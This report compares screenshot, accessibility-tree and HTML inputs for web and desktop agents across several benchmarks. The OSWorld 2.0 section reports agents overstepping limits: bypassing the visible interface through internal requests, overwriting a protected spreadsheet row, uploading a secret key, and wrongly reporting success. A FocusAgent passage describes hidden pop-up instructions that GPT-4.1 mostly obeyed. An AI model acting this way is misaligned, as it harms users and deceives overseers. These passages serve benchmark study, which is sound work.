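Anthropic's tool improved Claude's results much more on subtasks that involved filling in forms than on those that involved finding information. Claude completed 23.4 percent of the form subtasks with the benchmark's software and screenshots, and 88.9 percent with Anthropic's tool. On the information subtasks, it rose from 88.5 to 96.5 percent. Claude therefore probably had more trouble operating the forms than reading the screen, although it may also have failed to reach some of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 87.8 percent of the form subtasks with the benchmark's software, so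 the software can work with screenshots but may have suited Claude badly.

The tree agent beat even Anthropic's tool by 15.6 points, or 21 tasks. Part of this lead probably comes from the clean labels and the full view of the page. But Anthropic's tool may be better than the benchmark's software in ways unrelated to the input, which would hide some of the tree's advantage. Bedi and colleagues did not test Anthropic's tool with a tree, or the benchmark's software with an ordinary tree.

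A good tree also left many problems unsolved. Claude got 89.7 percent of the subtasks right with it but still failed almost half of the tasks. Bedi and colleagues examined Claude's runs by hand and found three common causes of failure:

- It left the patient-record system without information it would need later, and rarely went back for it.
- It avoided downloading and uploading files, even when the task required them.
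- It forgot details from earlier steps because it hadn't written them down, although the software gave it a place for notes.

An agent can make any of these mistakes even with a perfect view of the screen. Screenshots could make the first and third worse, because an agent that uses more steps on scrolling and missed clicks has fewer steps left for going back and more to remember.

### After training on screenshots

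Many of the models in these comparisons had little training in using computers from screenshots. Developers have since trained models specifically for this. Alibaba's training data for Qwen3-VL, for example, includes descriptions of interface elements, exercises in locating them and recordings of whole tasks.

Agents no longer need an accessibility tree to do well on OSWorld. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents a revised version of the benchmark, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results as of August 2026. On this version, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent and Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4 percent, both without a tree or special commands for running code. In Xie and colleagues' original comparison, the best screenshot-only result was 5.8 percent, by Google's Gemini Pro Vision.

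The newer agents had up to 100 steps instead of 15, but this explains only part of the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9 percent with 15 steps and 62.9 percent with 100. The revised tasks aren't strictly comparable with the original ones, and agents can still do some of them by typing commands into a terminal.

Testing whether an accessibility tree would still improve high screenshot-only scores requires running the same model on the same tasks with and without a tree. The leaderboard has only one pair of results that comes close to this. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a small model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, scored 47.3 percent with a tree in August 2025, and a version from the following month scored 48.0 percent without one. Both versions could run code. The tree was not essential to this agent, but the newer version may have had better training, which could have hidden any loss from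 removing the tree.

In EntWorld, the tree's advantage over screenshots was slightly larger after training, at 19.6 points for EntAgent-RL compared with 16.5 for the original model. But EntAgent-RL was trained on both inputs and started from a weak model. Yutori lists the original Qwen2.5-VL-32B at only 3.9 percent on OSWorld-Verified, even with 100 steps. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with a model trained to work from screenshots alone.

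HealthAdminBench offers better evidence because it tests a recent model with its maker's own tool for working from screenshots. The tree still had a 15.6-point advantage, though the benchmark's labels are cleaner than those in most real software. Training can also improve agents that read a tree. Bedi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen-3.5-27B on runs from 100 of their tasks, using the tree as input, and its success rate on the other 35 tasks rose from 17.1 to 40.0 percent. Training on screenshots will therefore close the gap only if it helps more than the same amount of training with a tree.

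## WorkArena: accessibility trees compared with full HTML

A structure-based agent can read a page's accessibility tree or its full HTML, and this choice can matter as much as the choice between text and images. Enomoto and colleagues compared the two formats on WorkArena, a set of office tasks in ServiceNow, a web platform that many large companies use for work such as IT requests and equipment orders. The strongest models did much better with HTML, while most weaker models did worse.

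WorkArena has 33 types of task, such as filling in a form, ordering an item, filtering a list or reading a chart. Each type has ten versions, which makes 330 tasks, and the agent has at most 15 steps for each task. The agent acts on an element by giving its identifier, and Playwright carries out the action.

### The size of each input

The table shows the average number of tokens GPT-5.1 received per step, including its instructions.

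| Input | Tokens per step |
|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 6,720 |
| Accessibility tree and screenshot | 7,446 |
| HTML | 56,653 |

The HTML input is more than eight times as long as the tree. *Building Browser Agents* illustrates the difference with a single form field for a parcel's weight, which takes over 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree.

Adding a screenshot to the tree used 726 more tokens, about a ninth of the tree input and less than a seventieth of the HTML input. Gou and colleagues estimate that text uses up to ten times as many tokens as a screenshot, which is about right for these trees but far too low for full HTML. Replacing text with screenshots may save less over a whole task if the agent needs extra steps to scroll. Other models and larger images can use more tokens per screenshot.

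Long inputs also take time. A follow-up paper, *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (Enomoto, Obara et al., 2026), reports that the open model Qwen3.5-122B took an average of 65.7 seconds per step when reading full HTML, including the wait for the website. At that speed, a 15-step task takes about 16 minutes.

### Which models benefit from HTML

The table lists some of the models and the percentage of tasks each completed. "High" and "low" refer to how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

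| Model | Tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high | 55.8 | 73.3 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, low | 49.1 | 57.9 | 55.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 67.0 | 53.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, high | 45.5 | 56.7 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, low | 28.5 | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| o3-mini, high | 39.7 | 32.1 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-120b, high | 46.7 | 38.8 | no image input |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 46.4 | 27.6 | no image input |
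| gpt-oss-20b, low | 20.0 | 18.2 | no image input |

Enomoto and colleagues conclude that HTML suits more capable models and the tree suits less capable ones. But a model's score with the tree doesn't predict which format will work better for it. With high reasoning, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about equally well with the tree, yet switching to HTML lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 18.8 points and raised Gemini's by 11.2. The difference probably depends on how well a model can use very long inputs. *WorkArena* (2024), which introduced the test, had already suggested that the ability to reason over such long pages emerged only in very large models.

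More reasoning doubled GPT-5.1's gain from switching from the accessibility tree to HTML, from 8.8 to 17.5 points, and nearly doubled Gemini's. But for gpt-oss-20b, the loss from switching grew from 1.8 to 18.8 points, because the extra reasoning helped it much more with the tree than with HTML.

With high reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored 3.9 points higher, a gain of 13 tasks, when it was given a screenshot along with the tree. A difference that small could be chance, but all five configurations of GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini improved at least slightly. The main comparison shows how much the choice of text matters, but it doesn't show how a screenshot-only agent would have done, because no agent saw only screenshots and every agent selected elements by identifier instead of coordinates.

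### Covered buttons and invented identifiers

To find out why the models differed, Enomoto and colleagues counted the actions that Playwright rejected. GPT-5.1 and Gemini made fewer of these errors in total with HTML than with accessibility trees, while gpt-oss-20b made more.

With HTML, all of these models made fewer clicks that landed on an element covering the target. This is probably because the HTML in this experiment included `z-index` values, which the tree lacked. Those values could prompt a model to close a covering element, such as the cookie notice, first.

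Most of gpt-oss-20b's extra errors were references to elements that didn't exist. A page's HTML contains many more identifiers than its accessibility tree, and the model apparently failed to track them all and generated false ones. Gemini made this mistake much more often with HTML when its reasoning budget was small, but not when it was larger. GPT-5.1 made it about equally often with both inputs.

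Enomoto and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the layout explanation directly. They could do so by removing `z-index` from the HTML and rerunning the agents. The error counts also leave out clicks on a wrong element that exists and accepts the click.

The gains were mostly in list tasks, which suggests that layout is only part of the explanation. GPT-5.1 completed a net 58 more tasks with HTML, about 51 of which involved filtering or sorting lists. Claude completed 48 more, about 39 of which involved filtering. The advantage of HTML may therefore depend heavily on how ServiceNow builds its list controls, and could be much smaller on other websites.

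The follow-up experiment points to another possible cause. Enomoto and colleagues took 59 steps from successful runs and searched for the smallest set of element texts and attributes whose removal made the agent fail. In 80 percent of cases, removing a single item was enough. The most common items were visible text and the `value` attribute, but `id` appeared in 16.9 percent of the sets and `class` in 10.2 percent. Developers use these two attributes to label elements for their own code, and accessibility trees normally omit them. A strong model might use a class name such as `filter-icon` to work out what an unlabeled picture does.

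Formatting accounts for some of the difference too. The HTML used tags to show which elements belong together, while the tree used indentation, and these models handle tags better. When Enomoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a tree with tags, its score rose from 55.8 to 60.0 percent, which reduced HTML's advantage from 17.5 to 13.3 points. When they replaced the tags in the HTML given to Gemini with indentation, HTML's advantage over the tree fell from 11.2 to 2.7 points.

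Newer models may also need HTML less. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, report that Gemini 3 Pro completed 79.7 percent of the same 330 tasks, apparently with an accessibility tree and a screenshot. That is higher than GPT-5.1's score with HTML. Gemini 3 Pro completed 88.3 percent of the list-sorting tasks but only 35.0 percent of the filtering tasks.

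### Shortening the text

A developer can also give the agent only part of the page. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) had a small model read the accessibility tree at each step and keep the lines that seemed useful. With GPT-5-mini selecting the lines, this removed about 60 percent of the tree on WorkArena. GPT-4.1's success rate barely changed, from 53.6 to 53.2 percent, while the weaker Qwen3-235B's rose from 27.0 to 38.2 percent. Qwen3-235B didn't improve on WebArena, another set of web tasks. With a different model selecting the lines, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost about four points on each test, mostly because the shortened tree left out something it needed.

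Selecting text also takes time. When Enomoto and colleagues adapted this method to full HTML and used a large model to select the text, selection took 106 seconds per page, longer than an entire step without it. They got better results with an ordinary program that a language model had improved by trial and error on WorkArena examples. The program cut the HTML to about a fifth of its length and the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds, while the agent kept 84 percent of its original success rate. Such a program has to suit the website, because the details that matter may differ between sites.

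A filter can also hide an obstacle that the agent needs to clear. Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on pages where a pop-up contained hidden malicious instructions. Without protection, GPT-4.1 followed them in 90.4 percent of runs. A filter and a written warning reduced this to 1.0 percent, but the agent completed only 2.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 51.8 percent without an attack. The filter had removed the pop-up and its close button from the text, but the pop-up stayed open and blocked clicks on the page behind it.

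### Past observations and changes

An agent that sees only the current page can't directly compare it with the page before its last action. Enomoto and colleagues therefore added accessibility trees from earlier steps. They also tried a shorter version with only the text that changed since the previous step. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and GPT-5.1's average input length.

| Past observations | Tokens per step | GPT-5.1, high | o3-mini, high | Gemini 2.5 Flash, low |
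|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,720 | 55.8 | 39.7 | 28.5 |
| Last 4 steps | 26,184 | 58.8 | 43.0 | 39.4 |
| Last 9 steps | 39,011 | 58.8 | 43.3 | 39.4 |
| Last 9 steps, changes only | 13,670 | 58.8 | 46.1 | 33.3 |

Past observations helped nearly every model. Agents that received them tended to repeat the same action less often, especially when they did little reasoning, probably because they could see when their last click had changed nothing and try something else.

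For GPT-5.1, the changes alone worked as well as the full trees and used about a third as many tokens. Gemini with little reasoning did better with the full trees, perhaps because it had trouble working out the page's state from a list of changes. All these tasks ended within 15 steps, and the researchers didn't test past observations in HTML, so the results may not carry over to longer tasks or inputs.

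Pages often change little between steps. Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Region4Web*, examined 12,009 pairs of consecutive actions on the same page in the Mind2Web recordings. In 52.9 percent of cases the action added or removed no elements, and in 74.4 percent it affected fewer than 5 percent of the page's elements.

Kwon and Lee built a system that takes advantage of this. When the agent opens a page, small models divide the accessibility tree into regions, such as a search form or a list of products, and describe the purpose of each. The agent's own model selects the relevant regions and receives them in full, with a short description of the others. Until the agent moves to another page, software updates this summary with any changes. The agent can also retrieve every region in full, which it did in 38.1 percent of tasks.

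Across four models on WebArena's 812 tasks, the system reduced the average page text from 6,437 to 3,671 tokens and raised the success rate by an average of 2.3 points. Sending changes was not enough by itself. On a smaller set of 165 tasks, GPT-5.1 completed 48.5 percent with the ordinary tree, 53.9 percent with the full system, and 46.1 percent when the system picked out individual elements instead of regions.

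### Signal-Driven Observation

Repeated page text could become a bigger problem on long tasks. If an agent kept every input from a 300-step task at the average lengths above, it would accumulate about 2 million tokens with the tree and 17 million with HTML. An agent can discard old pages, but it risks losing information it will need later.

Gaur and Lane (2026), in *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents*, argue that agents shouldn't read the whole page after every action in the first place. They believe that irrelevant text makes an agent reason less well, repeat itself and lose sight of its goal. Their proposed method separates reading the page from choosing actions:

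1. A reader model receives the task and the full accessibility tree. It returns a short list of relevant elements, with each element's purpose, current value and a reference that Playwright can use.
2. The main model uses this list, the original task and a record of past actions to plan several actions at once.
3. After each action, ordinary software checks for four signals: the page's address changed, a new interactive element such as a menu appeared, the action failed, or the page changed for a reason unrelated to the agent.
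4. If there is no signal, the browser carries out the next planned action without calling a model. If there is one, the reader looks at the page again and the main model makes a new plan.

Gaur and Lane illustrate Signal-Driven Observation with an invented task of buying wireless noise-cancelling headphones for under $200. The ordinary agent keeps the full text of every page. When a cookie notice covers the "Add to Cart" button, the agent clicks "Accept" and proceeds as if it had added the headphones. It then finds the cart empty, starts a new search and begins to buy a wired pair for $350. The agent with Signal-Driven Observation identifies the notice as an interruption, closes it and buys the right headphones, taking 12 actions and calling the reader six times.

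The example shows how the method should work, but Gaur and Lane report no experiments. Kwon and Lee's results are the closest evidence that it might help, since their system also avoids repeating unchanged text. But their agent still chooses one action at a time, so they didn't test carrying out several planned actions between readings.

Other evidence makes the benefit less certain. Gaur and Lane put a typical accessibility tree at 20,000 to 80,000 tokens, several times the averages that Enomoto and colleagues and Kwon and Lee measured. Gaur and Lane also describe the problem as independent of a model's capability, but GPT-5.1 did best on WorkArena with more than 50,000 tokens of HTML per step. Past observations helped most models on WorkArena instead of confusing them. Repeated text might still do harm over hundreds of steps, but none of these experiments tested that.

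Gaur and Lane discuss several weaknesses of their proposal. A price can change, or an error message can appear inside an existing element, without triggering any of the four signals. The reader may leave out something the main model needs. If the agent selects "Software" when the task requires "Hardware", the action succeeds and nothing prompts the agent to check it. The short lists also accumulate over a long task, so the agent eventually has to discard or summarize some of them.

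A cookie notice that slides into view would trigger a new reading, but a reader given only the tree could still miss that the notice covers a button. Gaur and Lane also allow the reader to use a screenshot.

### Long tasks without relying on screenshots

*WorkArena++* (Boisvert, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024), a later version of WorkArena, combines the original short tasks into longer, realistic workflows on the same platform. To set up a new employee, for instance, the agent creates a user account, orders a laptop and assigns it to that person. At the second of WorkArena++'s three levels, the agent receives a list of the steps. At the third, it has to find the instructions in a ticket and the company's help pages.

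Lù and Reddy tested models on 185 second-level tasks, with up to 50 steps for each. Gemini 3 Pro completed 41.6 percent of them, compared with 79.7 percent of the short tasks. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B fell from 33.3 percent on the short tasks to 2.2 percent. Length may not explain the whole drop, because every model failed all 57 tasks that involved dashboards, which suggests a problem specific to those tasks. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro's success rate would be about 60 percent, still well below its rate on the short tasks.

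An agent can also lose track of a task when its context contains no old page text. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts, the second of which depended on information from the first, and inserted records of unrelated tasks between them. These records contained the agent's thoughts, actions and page addresses, but not the pages themselves. With 150,000 tokens of context, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4 to 2.7 percent and o4-mini's from 46.2 to 21.2 percent. Many agents repeated the same useless action until they ran out of steps, and some continued the last unrelated task instead of their own.

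Those agents could read both the accessibility tree and a screenshot of the current page, so a poor view of the screen probably didn't cause the drop. The models are now old, and newer ones may handle long histories better. But a short context doesn't guarantee success. Gaur and Lane cite an experiment in which an agent called AgentFold ran out of turns on about 20 percent of long tasks, even though its context held only around 7,000 tokens.

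Recent models still struggle with long tasks when they work entirely in text. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) has 77 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal, so their failures can't come from misreading a screen or clicking in the wrong place. The best of 15 models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 37 tasks (48.1 percent), and only 16.8 percent of all runs succeeded. The benchmark's developers attribute much of the difficulty to sustaining productive work and finishing partial solutions. These tasks are too different from web tasks for a direct comparison with screenshot agents.

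## OSWorld 2.0: workflows of several hundred steps

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on desktop work that usually takes a person more than an hour. In XLANG Lab's results from June 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks. The same model completed 83.5 percent of the much shorter tasks in OSWorld-Verified. Scores have risen since then, but agents still fail most of the long tasks. All the agents in the June tests worked from screenshots, so the results can't show how much an accessibility tree would have helped. But many of the failures in the recorded runs could also happen to an agent that reads text.

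### The tasks

The 108 tasks range from filling in a visa application to editing a video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. A skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes in the original OSWorld. These times are rough because the two annotators who timed each task gave ranges, such as two to five hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, each a single action such as a click or a terminal command.

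XLANG Lab built or adapted 31 web services for the tasks, including stand-ins for Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Because the lab hosts these sites, they don't change unexpectedly the way the live sites in Online-Mind2Web do. In three quarters of the tasks, agents used at least two programs or websites. In 43 tasks, the agent needs information that is neither in the instructions nor in any obvious place, such as an employee number that appears only in an old report.

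In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and change what it should do. In a few others, the agent has to ask the user for something. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the user and answers only from a fixed set of facts. In the visa application, for example, the applicant's bank certificate shows $12,000 but the program costs $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked for a new certificate and checked it before submitting the application. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking.

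Each task has about 27 checkpoints on average. Ordinary programs verify most of them by inspecting the final files and records. A language model judges the others, such as whether an edited image looks right, and its judgments account for 11.5 percent of the total score.

The agents could take up to 500 steps. The Claude models used Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the other models wrote Python code to move the mouse and press keys. They could also open a terminal and run commands. For some models, XLANG Lab compared making one tool call per step with batching several.

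### Results in June 2026

The table shows the main results. Tool calls and costs are averages per task.

| Model | Tool calls per step | Tasks completed (%) | Partial score (%) | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6 | 54.8 | 482 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5 | 49.3 | 191 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2 | 48.9 | 597 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9 | 49.1 | 318 | $36 |
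| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0 | 49.5 | 150 | $26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3 | 41.5 | 253 | $22 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6 | 22.3 | 327 | $2 |

The agents usually did part of the work but rarely all of it. GPT-5.5 earned some credit on 88 of the 108 tasks and completed 14. It had scored 78.7 percent on the older test, according to R&D World (2026).

More steps would probably not have helped GPT-5.5, because it did about equally well with limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Batching seemed to help the two Opus models complete more tasks, though the gains were only two to five tasks. With batching, Opus 4.8 did at least as well in fewer rounds of looking and acting, taking 103 steps per task instead of 191.

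### Success on longer tasks

XLANG Lab grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. The table shows the percentage that each model completed.

| Human time | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 9.5 |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
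| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

None of these models completed a task in the longest group, but that group has only 17 tasks, so their true success rates could be somewhat above zero. An agent with a 10 percent chance of completing each task would fail all 17 about one time in six. The table also omits Opus 4.8, the best model in the June tests.

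For tasks of up to 137 minutes, the completion rate falls much more slowly than the *pⁿ* formula predicts, so length is only part of what makes a task hard. By that formula, an agent that completes 24 percent of half-hour tasks would complete less than 1 percent of two-hour tasks.

Even among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44 percent were hard for the agents (an average partial score below 0.3) and only 11 percent were easy (above 0.7). XLANG Lab attributes this to tasks that need quick reactions or close visual checking, which are difficult for an agent that sees only occasional screenshots. This is some of the best evidence in the benchmark that screenshots cause failures, but it comes from at most 25 tasks.

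### A pop-up that moves before the click

In one task, the agent has to choose the Deluxe Suite at a Paris hotel on a travel website. A promotional pop-up drifts around the page, and the agent has to close it before it can select the hotel. The agent takes a screenshot, finds the "Close" button and clicks where the button was, but the pop-up has moved by then and the click misses. The agent takes another screenshot and misses again for the same reason.

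If a button is 30 pixels wide and moves sideways at 20 pixels per second, a click aimed at its center will miss if it comes more than 0.75 seconds after the screenshot. Models often take several seconds to answer. More accurate grounding wouldn't help, because the coordinates were correct when the agent took the screenshot.

An accessibility tree that lists positions wouldn't help either, because those positions go out of date just as quickly. Playwright would normally block a click by identifier too, because it checks whether the element is moving, though a click event sent in code could work wherever the button was. The failure comes from using an old position, which can happen with text as well as images.

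GPT-5.5's approach to another task supports this explanation. The task was to reach a certain score in Chrome's dinosaur game, where obstacles keep moving toward the player. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page that read the game's pixels and sent the key presses itself. The script also relied on an image, but it could react without waiting for the model.

XLANG Lab describes some tasks with moving screens as structurally impossible for current screenshot agents, but agents did find ways around the pop-up. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the checkout page. So did GPT-5.5, after repeated trouble with the pop-up and unresponsive buttons:

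1. It typed short programs into the browser's address bar, which displayed parts of the website's own code on the screen.
2. From the screenshots, it worked out which internal request opens the checkout page.
3. It sent that request itself, naming the hotel and the Deluxe Suite, and then opened the checkout page by typing its address.

GPT-5.5 received full marks, although XLANG Lab counts this kind of shortcut as unsafe behavior. By its count, GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface, changed system settings or forced programs to close in 27 of the 108 tasks, and Opus 4.7 did so in 45.

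Only six tasks have screens that change between the screenshot and the action, so this problem explains little of the low overall scores. GPT-5.5 completed three of them, and completing all six would have raised its overall success rate from 13.0 to 15.7 percent.

### A purchase order that changes

In another task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form. The budget limits and approved suppliers are in a chat channel, and employees have sent their requests separately. While the agent is working, a new message makes an exception for a camera. A later one raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and names a different supplier.

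Each message triggers a notification in the corner of the screen that shows only its first few words. The agent has to open the channel, read the whole message, work out which entries are now wrong and correct them.

The agents failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the form intact but missed a late approval for a Salesforce purchase. MiniMax M3 also missed the approval and changed a row it should have left alone. GPT-5.5 edited the data inside the spreadsheet file directly and overwrote the protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it.

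Screenshots are not an obvious cause of any of these mistakes. The messages stay in the channel, so an agent that reads either images or text could find them by checking again before it finished. An agent that reads only the page's HTML might be more likely to miss a notification, because browsers usually display notifications outside the page. GPT-5.5 made its mistake while editing a file as text.

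GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten tasks whose instructions change partway through, a higher rate than they achieved overall. Ten tasks are too few to show whether such changes make success less likely.

### An expense claim with missing details

The third example is an expense claim for a trip to a conference and a talk at Stanford. The agent has to follow a reimbursement policy, find receipts in an inbox, check them against bank records and submit the claim with supporting documents. One run took 493 steps. Its main stages show how long the agent had to remember what it had read:

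| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 9 | Read the policy's account codes for different types of expense |
| 97 to 102 | Read two receipts for accommodation |
| 139 | Opened an old claim to find the employee number and cost center |
| 249 | Compared the receipts with the bank records |
| 274 | Ran a script to create three documents for the claim |
| 290 | Filled in the first page of the new claim |
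| 492 | Submitted the claim |

The agent earned a partial score of 0.76. It submitted all five expenses but made mistakes with the location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the supporting documents.

XLANG Lab attributes errors like these to agents keeping important facts only in their written reasoning, which they compress as the task continues. For example, the agent read the account codes at step 9 and still needed them about 280 steps later.

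An agent that reads text has to remember the same facts. Claude also forgot earlier details in HealthAdminBench when it had an unusually good accessibility tree. Long, mostly text-based coding sessions have a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a newer model, explains that each automatic summary of a session can leave out details such as why an earlier fix failed. OpenAI now lets the model keep notes and search earlier parts of a session to reduce this loss.

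Screenshots could still make the problem worse. An agent can copy an amount exactly from text, but with an image it first has to read the amount correctly. One of the receipts lists the price of four nights, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, and an agent could save one of those figures instead of the total. If a claim contains a wrong amount, the final form doesn't show whether the agent misread the receipt or forgot the right amount. Giving agents a text copy of every document would help separate these causes, but XLANG Lab didn't test this.

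### Clicks, code and repairs

XLANG Lab reports that GPT-5.5 spent 78 percent of its action budget on code, files and APIs. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37 percent on these and 37 percent on the graphical interface.

A count in the appendix of *OSWorld 2.0* gives somewhat different proportions. The paper classifies 77 of GPT-5.5's 108 runs, or 71 percent, as mainly code, 22 as a mixture and 5 as mainly interface work. The figures for Opus 4.7 are 15, 51 and 29. By either measure, GPT-5.5 relied much more on code than Opus 4.7 did.

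Code lets an agent avoid small buttons and moving pop-ups, but it can produce the wrong kind of result. In a presentation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial and identified the animation it had to create, but then made a series of finished images instead of slide objects the user could edit.

XLANG Lab classified the agents' activity and found that recovery and repair together took up less than 7 percent of it for every model. The researchers expect that more monitoring and repair would improve results on long tasks. This seems likely, but the low figure could mean either that agents notice mistakes and do nothing about them or that they never notice them. In the second case, more time for repairs would help only if the agents also checked their work better.

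XLANG Lab had GPT-5.5 label the problems in each run, and people then checked the labels. A run can have several labels. The table shows how many of each model's 108 runs had each problem.

| Problem | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 22 | 50 |
| Lost track of the goal or a requirement | 52 | 58 |
| Repeated attempts without getting closer to the goal | 61 | 98 |
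| Stopped too early or wrongly reported success | 90 | 86 |
| Produced a result that was close but not correct | 92 | 91 |
| Ran short of steps or time | 1 | 26 |
| Possible fault in the scoring or test environment | 46 | 43 |

Stopping too early was far more common than running out of steps, which fits GPT-5.5's failure to improve with a higher step limit. Nearly all of Opus 4.7's runs included repeated attempts, even though recovery and repair took up little of its total activity. The last row suggests that some failures may not have been entirely the agent's fault. In the visa task, for instance, Opus 4.7 lost credit because of a problem in the scoring program.

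### No accessibility-tree condition

XLANG Lab concludes that the agents' main weakness is keeping track of a task, not operating the interface. The purchase order and expense claim examples support this. But no agent received an accessibility tree, so OSWorld 2.0, unlike the original OSWorld, doesn't compare inputs and can't show what share of the failures comes from using screenshots.

According to the labels, Opus 4.7 misread or missed something on the screen in almost half of its runs, although the labels don't show how often this made the task fail. GPT-5.5 had this problem less than half as often, probably in part because it used the interface less, yet it completed about as many tasks as Opus 4.7 running with one tool call per step. Using the interface less was therefore not enough to give GPT-5.5 a clear advantage. This comparison is only weak evidence about screenshots because the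 models differ in many other ways.

XLANG Lab also grouped tasks by type of difficulty and compared scores across the groups. A task can belong to several groups. The table gives partial scores in percent.

| What makes the task difficult | Number of tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen changes before the agent acts | 6 | 57.8 | 36.1 |
| The agent must judge positions or shapes precisely | 45 | 51.2 | 43.9 |
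| The agent must edit images, video, sound or 3D models | 30 | 47.0 | 44.0 |
| New information arrives during the task | 10 | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| The agent must find information that nobody has pointed out | 43 | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| The agent must keep track of many items | 43 | 50.6 | 52.5 |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.5 | 49.1 |

XLANG Lab says all the agents are particularly weak at handling hidden information and keeping track of many items. These scores only partly support that view. Opus 4.7 scored slightly above its average on both kinds of task and below it on visual tasks, so visual perception may have limited it more than XLANG Lab's conclusion suggests. GPT-5.5 showed no such pattern. XLANG Lab based its view partly on a closer reading of the runs, which also considered whether each difficulty caused the agent to fail.

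An accessibility tree might not help with many of the visual tasks. In one, the agent has to put a black box over every spider in a video from a computer game. The agent wrote a script to draw the boxes, but the script put one on the right of the picture when the spider was on the left. A tree could list the video editor's buttons but wouldn't show where the spider was, so the agent needed to understand the images better.

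Other mistakes happened after the agent had read the screen correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a secret access key in a program file at step 56 of a task, and by step 391 it had uploaded the file to a code-sharing website. It received full marks for the task, although a separate safety check detected the leak. Reading the file as text would probably not have prevented the leak, because the agent had already recognized what the key was for.

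### Scores since June 2026

Companies have since reported much higher scores, but many of these are partial scores. In September 2026, OpenAI reported partial scores of 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra on the tasks that work without an internet connection. The closest comparison from June is GPT-5.5's partial score of 49.5 percent, not the 13.0 percent of tasks it completed.

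The two measures are easy to confuse because Epoch AI charts the percentage of tasks completed, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial score. The table shows some of the results Steel.dev has collected, with Opus 4.8 for comparison.

| Model | Tested by | Partial score (%) | Tasks completed (%) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9 | 41.7 | Modified tasks and scoring |
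| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6 | not given | Offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6 | not given | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2 | not given | Offline tasks only, best of three runs |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3 | 31.4 | 500-step limit |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9 | 32.0 | August version of the benchmark |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 65.7 | not given | Offline tasks only |
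| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7 | 27.3 | 500-step limit |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 54.8 | 20.6 | June version of the benchmark |

Steel.dev has no score for two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

Differences in test conditions make it hard to say which model is best. Claude Fable 5.1 seems to be 5.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the scoring for its test, which seems to have raised scores. According to Tabbit, a website that reproduces Anthropic's figures, Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4 percent in the same comparison, about 5 points more than in Anthropic's earlier test. Fable 5.1 was therefore 2.5 points ahead of Opus 5 under the modified conditions. GPT-6 Astra was 2.4 points ahead of Opus 5 on the offline tasks, where Opus 5 scored 70.2 percent, so the two models have about the same lead over Opus 5.

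A higher partial score doesn't always mean more completed tasks. An agent from the company Simular had a partial score of 73.0 percent and completed 28.3 percent of the tasks. In Snorkel AI's test, Opus 5 had a lower partial score, 68.3 percent, but completed 31.4 percent. Snorkel AI and Simular both helped develop the benchmark, so their tests are not fully independent of it.

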